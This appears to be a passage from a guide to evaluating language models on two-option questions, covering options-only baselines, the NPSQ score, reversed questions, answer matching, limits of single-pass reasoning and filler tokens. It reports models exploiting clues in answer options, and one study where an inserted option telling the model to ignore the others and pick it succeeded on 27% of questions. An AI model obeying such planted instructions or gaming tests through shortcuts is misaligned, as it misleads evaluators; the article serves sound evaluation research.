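- **Guessing the question.** They had each model write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was close to that of the plain options-only prompt.

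Balepur and colleagues read 50 cases from ARC in which Llama 2 wrote its own question and then chose the correct answer. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question it had written, and 42% of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the original. None had the same wording, so Llama 2 is less likely to have simply memorized the originals.

Newer models seem to be better at answering without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran 12 models with no worked examples, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC without the questions. They also read reasoning written by three of the models. When a model tried to guess the question and then picked the correct option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option. Some of the reasoning was much less impressive, such as choosing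 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose, though the reasoning in this study passed three checks of whether it did.

If a model scores above chance when it sees only the options, the options contain useful information about the answer. That information may not be trivial, and the model may not rely on it when it also sees the question.

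### Why 75% with the question and 60% without is ambiguous

Suppose the model in the invented test gets 60% in an options-only run, perhaps because the names it tends to pick are correct more often. With 200 independent questions, that is about three standard errors above 50%. The model scores 75% with the questions, so the gap is 15 points.

Having the questions helped overall, since the model got 60 more of the 400 prompts right with them. But the 15-point gap isn't the share of the test that the model solved by using the question. Under the know-or-guess formula, the 75% score with the questions corresponds to knowing half of the answers, and the 60% score without them corresponds to knowing a fifth from the options alone. These scores are compatible with two possibilities. The model may still rely on the options for that fifth, in which case it needs the question for 30% of the test.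 Or it may ignore the clues in the options once it can read the question, in which case it needs the question for 50%.

They are also compatible with very different sets of answers:

| Overlap between the runs | Right in both | Right only with the question | Right only without it | Wrong in both | Accuracy with the question where the options-only answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as large as possible | 240 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 37.5% |
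| no relationship | 180 | 120 | 60 | 40 | 75% |
| as small as possible | 140 | 160 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is the most informative. In the first row, the model's options-only answer was wrong on 160 prompts, and it gets only 60 of those right when it sees the question. This is below chance, so whatever misled it without the question probably still misleads it. In the second row, the model does equally well whether its options-only answer was right or wrong, so there is no sign that the options alone influence its answer.

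A label preference can produce overlap too. If the model favours A in both runs, it will tend to succeed in both on the prompts where A is correct, even if the options contain no clues. The tester should therefore make separate tables for the prompts where A is correct and those where B is correct.

*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports almost the same options-only score, 59.6%, for COPA, a real two-option test about causes and effects. It splits the questions into 190 that the model trained only on the options got right in all three of its runs and 310 others. BERT, an early language model, got 83.9% on the first group and 71.9% on the second. The stronger RoBERTa got 91.6% and 85.3%. Both scored far above chance on the second group, so neither relied only on clues in the options, but BERT probably used them more.

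Even this comparison needs some caution, because questions with an obvious correct option may also be easier for a model that does use the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) likewise found that models were much more accurate on questions they could answer from the options alone. It uses a majority vote of three strong models to look for shortcuts, because any single model's results were noisier.

### Measuring how far the question shifts the probabilities

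With log probabilities, a tester can measure the effect of the question on each option. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, proposed a score for this called the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ. For an option x, a question Q and the set of options C, it is

NPSQ = [ln P(x | Q, C) − ln P(x | C)] / [−ln P(x | C)]

The score is a fraction. The numerator is the change in the option's log probability when the question is added, and the denominator is the largest increase possible, since a log probability can't go above zero. A score of 0 means the question didn't change the option's probability, 1 means it made the option certain, and a negative score means it made the option less likely. The tester takes the option with the higher score as the model's choice.

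In the prompt about Lena, Omar and Priya, "A" (Omar) had a probability of 0.31 and "B" (Priya) 0.62. Suppose that without the facts and the question, the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.30. For Priya, the score is (−0.48 + 1.20)/1.20:

| Option | Without the question | With the question | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.60 | 0.31 | −1.29 |
| Priya | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Priya wins, as she did on the ordinary reading, and the answer clearly depended on the question.

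Cho and colleagues also counted how often the options mattered more than the question. They took the model's top two options and split the first option's lead over the second into the part present without the question and the part the question added. The first part was larger for about 20% to 40% of answers when the model answered with labels, and 50% to 60% when it compared continuations. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with labels, the part present without the question was larger for about a fifth of the correct answers.

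They then replaced one wrong option with the irrelevant "Hello, everyone." When continuations were compared on HellaSwag without normalisation, Llama chose this option 93% of the time because the phrase is so common. With NPSQ, it almost never did. This isn't surprising, because NPSQ's numerator is nearly the same as the "relative to no question" correction described earlier for continuations. NPSQ helped less with labels. When the replacement option told the model to ignore the others and pick it, Llama did so on 27% of MMLU questions with the ordinary reading and 10% with NPSQ.

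The main weakness of NPSQ is that it discounts everything the model infers from the options alone. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.98 without the question and 0.97 with it. The correct option's NPSQ is −0.51. The wrong option's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, so its NPSQ is 0.10. NPSQ therefore selects the wrong option, even though the model was almost sure of the right answer both times. NPSQ seems more useful for finding answers that barely depended on the question than as a replacement for accuracy.

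### Questions that reverse the answer

A stronger check is to keep the options and change the question so that the other option becomes correct. In the running example, one word is enough:

| Version | Facts | Who is the youngest of the three? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Lena is older than Omar. Omar is older than Priya. | Priya |
| Reversed | Lena is older than Omar. Omar is younger than Priya. | Omar |

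Both versions have the same options, so a program can't tell which is correct from the options alone. A program that always favours Priya gets exactly one of the two versions right.

Scoring the versions separately would give that program 50%. If a mark requires getting both right, it gets zero, and so does a program that always answers A, as long as the options stay in the same order. Random guessing gets 25%. Requiring both versions to be right is stricter than requiring the right answer in both halves of a swapped pair, where a program that sticks to one arbitrary name can still get 50%. The two checks also work well together, using four prompts per question.

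The Winograd questions mentioned earlier, such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase, come in pairs of this type. *Back to Square One* gave a trained RoBERTa model a point only if it got both questions in a pair right, which lowered its score from 89.7% to 79.4%. This is the lowest pair score possible with 89.7% accuracy on single questions (2 × 89.7 − 100), so the model must have got exactly one question right in every pair it failed, by picking the same noun for both. When the model saw only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", it got 64.9% of single questions right but only 33.9% of pairs.

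Yes/no tests can use the same method. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) pairs questions about an image that differ in one detail, such as whether it contains a white drape and whether it contains a purple one. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so a model that always outputs "yes" scores zero.

Writing reversed questions by hand is slow, so Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built them from existing ones. They looked for two questions where the correct answer to each closely matched a wrong option of the other. For example, if "the sun" answers one question and "the rain" answers the other, both questions can use that pair of options. They built a set of 820 from six commonsense tests with 7,611 questions.

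Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the original questions, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91. Balepur and Rudinger concluded that the high-ranking models had not ranked high by exploiting the options. The correlations are good evidence that no model depended on the options much more than the others did, but the order would also have stayed the same if all the models had depended on them about equally.

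Reversed questions can be harder or less natural than the originals. For COPA, five people wrote 500 reversed questions. In one, "The woman hummed to herself" became "The woman trembled", so the correct cause changed from a good mood to nervousness. Other people got 100% on a sample of the originals and 97% on a sample that included reversed questions, and they agreed with each other less often on the second sample. Reversing questions also doesn't remove shortcuts in the question itself. If "younger" always appears in the version where Omar is correct, a model could learn that link from the worked examples, so the tester should vary which wording goes with which answer.

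### Letting the model answer freely

Another way to prevent clues in the options is to show no options. Chandak and colleagues prefer this method, which they call answer matching, to multiple choice. One model writes a reply, and a second model, the matcher, compares it with a reference answer. The matcher doesn't have to solve the problem. It is instructed to accept replies that are more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog", and numbers within 1% of the reference.

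Chandak and colleagues first tried this on the hard mathematics problems mentioned in the opening section, where a program can check the answers exactly. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for what chance would produce:

| Way of scoring the model | Agreement with the exact check |
|---|---|
| Matcher with the reference (DeepSeek V3) | 0.98 |
| Matcher with the reference (Qwen3 1.7B) | 0.97 |
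| Judge without a reference (DeepSeek V3) | 0.72 |
| Asking about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing continuations | 0.07 |

Having the reference mattered much more than having a large model. Asking about each option separately gave about 50% accuracy, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often counted different problems as correct. Similar totals can also hide this kind of mismatch in an options-only test.

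Chandak and colleagues graded by hand about 800 replies written in ordinary language for each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and the difficult science test GPQA Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Multiple choice and judges without a reference did much worse, and most of the judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice because models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They often solved the problem first, reached an answer that wasn't listed, and started again. Answer matching offers no such saving over a test of immediate answers.

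Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the order of the models changed. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models dropped, including a Llama 70B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The order did not change in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which compared both methods on 850 items across six models. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, but the models ranked the same whichever of three graders scored them. Rankings are probably more likely to change when many models have similar scores, as in the comparison of 17 models by Chandak and colleagues.

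### Objections to answer matching

One objection to the matcher is that some of its mistakes don't average out. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that graders with only a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out. Using several graders doesn't help, because they all have the same incomplete reference. A model might also inflate its score by giving several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, and their instructions to the matcher allow a reply to include additional correct answers. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that a model that does well only with the matcher looks suspicious.

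A bigger limitation is that many questions have no single short answer. "Which of these best describes inflation?" makes little sense without the options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had one correct answer, they discarded more than half. Many of the discarded questions were about law, psychology and history, so the remaining test leaned towards science and mathematics. A matcher that has only one reference answer also can't grade a translation or a proof, because either can be right in many ways. It is easier to record which of two actions a model chose when it answers in its own words, as in the moral dilemmas discussed earlier, because there are only two decisions to recognise.

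### When two options are still the better choice

Two-option questions suit tasks that are a choice between two things, such as which of two sentences is grammatical or which of two replies is safer. They also work better than free answers when a question has many acceptable answers but the tester cares about one particular mistake. For example, TruthfulQA pairs a true answer with a specific common falsehood, which a model answering freely might avoid by being vague.

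The format also suits base models, which may not write a usable answer, and developers who want to score hundreds of versions of a model during training. It is the obvious choice for someone who needs the probability of each option or wants to know what a model can do immediately. For questions like the one about Lena, Omar and Priya, a free answer is a name, so a tester could easily run both the two-option and free-answer versions and have a program check the name without a matcher. The free-answer version is a little harder because the model can also answer "Lena".

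## What immediate answers show about reasoning

Even when a model's answer depends on the question, it isn't obvious how the model produced it. In the question about Lena, Omar and Priya, the model could have compared the three ages, reproduced the answer to a similar puzzle in its training data or picked the name that came last. An immediate answer (one with no reasoning tokens before it) is especially hard to interpret because there are no steps to read.

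### From the end of the prompt to the answer token

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists one layer at a time, using information from each token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the final token's list. Here, the final token is the colon after "Answer".

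The developer fixes the number of layers when designing the model. Qwen3-1.7B has 28, for example, and Qwen3-4B has 36. A longer prompt gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but each token still goes through the same number of layers. A question about the youngest of thirty people therefore gets no more sequential steps than a question about the youngest of three.

An immediate answer can still involve several steps. One layer might represent that Priya is younger than Omar, a later one might compute that she is the youngest of the three, and a third might find the letter next to her name. But the model can't write down an intermediate result and read it again.

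When a model reasons in writing, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. If the model writes 50 tokens before its answer, the answer comes from 51 successive passes, and the last pass can be very easy. For example, after writing "so Priya is the youngest", the model only has to find the letter of the option that names her.

Some models run the same layers more than once in each pass, which is called looping or recurrent depth. If the number of loops is fixed, the model's depth is still fixed. For example, Raschka, who writes about how language models work, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI used looping for part of GPT-6 Astra. Raschka thought this highly likely but noted that OpenAI hadn't confirmed it, and he quoted the company's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth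 is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### What the proofs say about one pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a threshold circuit. A threshold circuit is a network of gates, each of which checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output.

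Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than a fixed power of its length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC0. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If anything, this assumption gives the model too much precision, since real models use a fixed amount.

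Many problems seem to need more depth as they grow. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass.

The limit applies to problems with arbitrarily long inputs, so it can't explain a failure on any particular question. For any finite set of questions, a large enough shallow circuit can store all the answers in a table. For a single two-option question whose correct answer is A, a circuit that always outputs A is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a transformer may easily solve small cases of a problem it can't solve in general.

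Their result is also about getting every case right, while a tester measures average accuracy. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. In one of their tasks, the model gets a list of rearrangements of five objects and must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying them all in order. There are 60 possible answers, and He, Fan and colleagues take the ceiling for long lists to be the guessing rate, 1 in 60.

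Researchers trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each item solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those written results. Models trained to answer immediately did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Adding layers increased the list length at which this happened.

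Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit in theory. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without written reasoning inside TC0, while transformers with unlimited written steps can carry out any computation. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a second result by Merrill and Sabharwal, that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input length.

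Testers can learn much more about a model's limits by varying the size of the problem than by relying on a single score. For example, they can measure accuracy on questions about 3, 6, 12 and 24 people instead of only three.

### More internal passes for models that pick from fixed options

If a model's depth limits what it can answer immediately, running some of its layers again should help most on the questions that need the most steps. Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*. Typed decision models pick from a list of options in one pass, without writing any text. The researchers trained six of them, with 0.4 to 4 billion parameters, to run roughly the middle third of their layers up to four times. For comparison, they also trained single-pass versions with the same data and settings.

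One of the tasks, StepGame, describes where objects are in relation to each other and asks about two of them. The training stories had at most five statements, and the "longer stories" in the table had six to ten. The familiar tasks are new questions of the types used in training, and the unfamiliar ones come from tests that played no part in training. Figures are accuracy in percent:

| Model | Familiar tasks, one pass / four | Longer stories, one pass / four | Unfamiliar tests, one pass / four |
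|---|---|---|---|
| Von (0.4B) | 92.8 / 93.9 | 70.6 / 85.7 | 50.9 / 54.1 |
| Ettin-1B | 93.9 / 94.6 | 80.2 / 90.7 | 48.7 / 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3 / 90.9 | 57.7 / 60.2 | 54.6 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 / 93.0 | 62.0 / 72.1 | 60.4 / 62.0 |

All four models gained most on the longer stories, though Qwen3-1.7B gained only 2.5 points there. Berghaus and colleagues also generated stories in which every statement was necessary. As these got longer, Von's accuracy fell to the midpoint between its best level and chance at 6.4 statements with one pass and at 9.6 with four passes.

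The controls make depth a convincing explanation. When the looped models ran with only one pass, they scored within about two points of the single-pass versions on longer stories. Training Von's single-pass version with as much computation as the looped one didn't close the gap. Giving Von separate layers for the extra passes came close to the looped result but needed nearly twice the parameters.

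These models never write, so their gains can't come from a clearer answer format or a better reading of the reply. Both factors complicate most comparisons with written reasoning. The experiment is narrow, though, because the researchers trained the models on this kind of puzzle. The gains on unfamiliar tests were smaller, and scores on some tests fell.

### Right answers from wrong steps

On a two-option question, a model can also get the right answer by making two mistakes. Suppose a coin starts heads up, four people each either flip it or leave it alone, and the question is whether it's still heads up. Misreading whether one person flipped the coin reverses the answer, so a second misreading restores the correct one.

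Say the model reads each person's action correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all four steps are right is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. The answer is also right if exactly two steps are wrong, which can happen in six ways, or if all four are wrong:

0.6561 + 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² + 0.1⁴ = 0.7048

So the model answers correctly 70.5% of the time, and about one in 14 of its right answers comes from faulty steps. For n steps that are each right with probability p, the accuracy is

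(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ)/2

Here is how that develops with a p of 0.9:

| Steps | Answer right | All steps right | Share of right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 81.0% | 1% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 65.6% | 7% |
| 8 | 58.4% | 43.0% | 26% |
| 16 | 51.4% | 18.5% | 64% |

The model gets each step right nine times out of ten, but with 16 steps it scores only about 51%, barely above chance. Such a score is therefore poor evidence that the model can't follow the flips.

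The know-or-guess formula doesn't recover the share of flawless reasoning chains either. For the four-step question, it converts 70.5% accuracy into 41%, well below the true 65.6%, because an error here produces a wrong answer instead of a guess. If an error in any step made the model guess between yes and no, accuracy would be 82.8% with the same 65.6% of flawless chains. A tester who sees only the final answers can't tell whether errors produce wrong answers or guesses.

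A tester can look for mistakes that cancel out by asking about intermediate results in separate prompts, such as which side of the coin faces up after two people have had their turns. Questions with many possible answers also help, because two mistakes will seldom lead to the right one. If the model writes out its reasoning, the tester can read the steps, though they may not be the ones that produced the answer.

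### The same questions with and without written reasoning

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of immediate answers and written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). It collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written reasoning raised average scores by 14.2 points on tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without it.

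They then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but were small or absent on PIQA and WinoGrande, the two-option tests discussed earlier. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. There was no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, so having several steps wasn't enough for a question to benefit.

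Sprague and colleagues concluded that written reasoning mostly helps with carrying out calculations and manipulating symbols. That fits the account of depth above, since these tasks involve many small steps that depend on each other. But they tested models from 2024 or earlier, so written reasoning could now make a difference on tests where it made none then.

In the newest comparison, He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. They let each model write its reasoning, then erased the text and had the model answer without it. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the text did.

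Neither result proves that the models reached their answers through the reasoning a reader would follow in the text. Accuracy probably survived the sentence shuffle because the answer was still in the text. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. The drop may also overstate the limits of a single pass, since the developers trained these models to reason before answering and did little to make them good at answering immediately. Nobody knows how well a single pass could possibly do on competition mathematics, so we can't tell from the theory how much of the drop was unavoidable.

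These questions were open-ended. On a two-option test, the same loss of ability would lower the score less, because guessing alone gets about half the answers right.

A model with a low immediate score may still be able to reason its way to the answers. Suppose the model in the invented test scores 95% when it can write out its reasoning first. Its 75% on immediate answers would then measure what it gets right in one pass, including the effect of its preference for A. Written reasoning usually weakens position effects, so the tester should check whether that explains the gain. Without its preference for A, the model would have scored an estimated 78% on immediate answers, so removing the preference would account for only about 3 of the 20 points.

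Comparing immediate answers with written reasoning requires a model that allows both, which rules out several of the strongest commercial models. The two runs should use the same questions in the same orders, and the tester should count the questions that the model answered correctly in only one run. If the model got 50 questions right only with written reasoning and 10 only without it, those 10 are worth reading, because the reasoning may have led the model away from a correct answer or the answer key may be wrong.

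### Competition mathematics without writing

In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured how well recent models solve mathematics problems when they have to answer immediately. The answers were mostly numbers rather than a choice between two options, so guessing would rarely have worked.

Greenblatt first had to find problems that the models hadn't memorised. Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right on well-known competition sets, including MATH and past AIME papers, without any written reasoning, and its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, so this was strong evidence that it had memorised the answers.

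He therefore assembled 907 mostly easy problems from less obvious sources, including about 600 from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle-school students. Accuracy on these problems fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Each prompt began with ten solved examples, and for the Claude models it ended with the reply already begun as "Answer:".

Opus 4.5 got about 45% of the problems right when answering immediately and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Anyone who had only the first number would badly underestimate the model. But 45% is impressive for immediate answers to problems that take a good student a minute or more.

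The immediate score rose when the prompt contained extra text with no new information. Repeating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's accuracy to 51%, as did adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well. The gain from adding the numbers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0000004).

The filler tokens themselves seem to matter. The prompt described the filler as extra space to work on the problem, which might have improved performance by acting as encouragement, but the results stayed practically the same when Greenblatt changed that description.

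Extra tokens give the model more lists of numbers to work on in parallel, but no more layers. They can help when one pass has enough layers for a problem but too little room, for example because the problem needs several separate calculations. Repeating a problem may help in another way, since every token in the second copy can draw on all of the first. Such gains are consistent with He and colleagues' theorem that filler can't raise accuracy above a task's ceiling, because a model can start well below that ceiling.

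Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to benefit measurably from the extra tokens. Repeating the problem generally worked better than filler in weaker models, while the best models gained about the same from both. Very large amounts of filler often lowered accuracy. Greenblatt couldn't rule out that the extra tokens help only with arithmetic, which was a large part of many of the problems.

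An effect of this size would be easy to miss on a two-option test, because under the know-or-guess formula 45% and 51% become 72.5% and 75.5%, a gain of only 3 points. A tester should still avoid comparing a model given each question once with one given it five times.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing out their steps when their base models predict text better, so immediate answers will probably keep improving.

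### Two-step questions with known facts

Mathematics mixes many skills, so researchers often study the simplest case of reasoning in one pass, which is combining two facts. An example is the question "Was the composer of *Fidelio* born in Bonn or Vienna?" The model needs to know that Beethoven composed *Fidelio* and that he was born in Bonn. The question doesn't mention Beethoven, so the model has to identify him itself.

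A wrong answer could mean that the model didn't know one of the facts. The tester should therefore ask for each fact separately before asking the combined question:

1. Ask who composed *Fidelio* and where Beethoven was born. Free answers are better here, because half of all guesses would pass a two-option check.
2. Keep the questions where the model got both facts right.
3. Ask the combined question and require an immediate answer.
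4. Ask it again without the first clue, as "Was the composer born in Bonn or Vienna?", to see whether the model prefers one city anyway.

Suppose 300 questions pass the check, and the model gets 210 of the combined questions right, or 70%. By the know-or-guess formula, it combined the facts on 40% of the questions and guessed on the rest. If it also gets 65% right without the first clue, most of its accuracy above chance may not come from combining facts.

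A model can answer correctly about each of two facts and still fail a question that combines them. Researchers call these failures the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that found such a gap and studies of what happens inside the models. In those studies, a model often identified the linking person or thing correctly in one layer, but later layers didn't use it.

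A tester can avoid the problem of missing knowledge by putting the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives the model seven short sentences: three that give a person's birth year, three that match one person's birth year to another's, and a final question about a birth year. An invented version might include "Ana was born in 1961" and "Dan was born in the same year as Ana", then end with a question about when Dan was born. Guessing among the three years is correct 33.3% of the time.

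No model in that study reliably did better than guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The largest models showed early signs of the ability, but these mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of other text. Asking first who was born in the same year as Dan would split the task into two one-step questions.

This result was surprisingly poor for such a simple task, but it may not hold for all current models. According to the paper, larger models trained on more data could well do better. Greenblatt also reported that repeating the question helps recent models combine facts without writing out their reasoning, so they can probably do this at least some of the time.

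Training can also make a model look better at combining facts than it is. If many texts mention *Fidelio* and Bonn together, the model may link the two directly, without using Beethoven. Zhang and Chen (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* by training models on invented facts. In the decisive test questions, the linking person or thing had never appeared in a two-step training example, so the models couldn't have learned a direct link.

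A standard transformer and two looped designs answered almost none of these questions correctly. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that feed the linking item back in as if it were a token, which is close to letting the model write it down internally. When trained to predict only the final answer, two of the three versions answered almost every question correctly. When the models were trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, accuracy rose at first and then declined, though the models still recalled both facts.

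So a model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them, even when its design allows it to. The invented facts make this a clean result, but it is weak evidence of how often large commercial models fail, because those have seen far more varied examples.

### Reasoning, recall or pattern matching

A high immediate score has three main explanations. The model may have worked out the answers from the facts in each question. It may have recalled the answers from training, as Opus 4.5 probably did with the well-known competition problems. Or it may have used a shortcut that often gives the right answer, such as picking the person named last.

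All three predict the same answer to the original question about Lena, Omar and Priya, where Priya is both the youngest and the last name in the facts. Small changes make them predict different answers:

| Version | Facts | Reasoning | Recall of the original | Picking the last name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lena is older than Omar. Omar is older than Priya. | Priya | Priya | Priya |
| New names | Tarek is older than Ines. Ines is older than Jun. | Jun | a guess | Jun |
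| One fact changed | Lena is older than Omar. Omar is younger than Priya. | Omar | Priya | Priya |
| Facts in the other order | Omar is older than Priya. Lena is older than Omar. | Priya | Priya | Omar |

To separate reasoning from recall, the tester can use the reversed questions described earlier, such as the version with one fact changed. A model that recalls the original will keep giving the old answer and score well below 50%, which is much clearer evidence than a score near chance. New names separate recall from pattern matching, because a memorised answer doesn't help with Tarek, Ines and Jun, while the pattern still works. Swapping the order of the facts separates reasoning from pattern matching, because the last name mentioned is now the wrong answer.

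The tester should run each version on many questions and compare accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% on the originals, 89% with new names, 88% with a changed fact and 55% with the facts in the other order. Recall is then an unlikely explanation. Picking the last name isn't the whole explanation either, since that would give close to 0% on both of the last two versions. The model may be able to combine the facts only when they come in a convenient order.

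Each control rules out only the patterns it breaks, so the tester should also vary the wording, as with any reversed question. An options-only test detects patterns in the options but misses those in the question. The tester can also add people to the chain. Picking the last name works equally well for any number of people, so if accuracy falls as the chain grows, even with the facts in a convenient order, the model is probably doing something that takes steps.

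The explanations can also be true together. On the *Fidelio* question, a model that reasons still has to recall who composed the opera. A model might also recall the answers to some questions and work out others, so that the average for each version combines both. Comparing the versions question by question shows this better than comparing totals, because it identifies the memorised questions, where the model keeps its old answer after the facts change.
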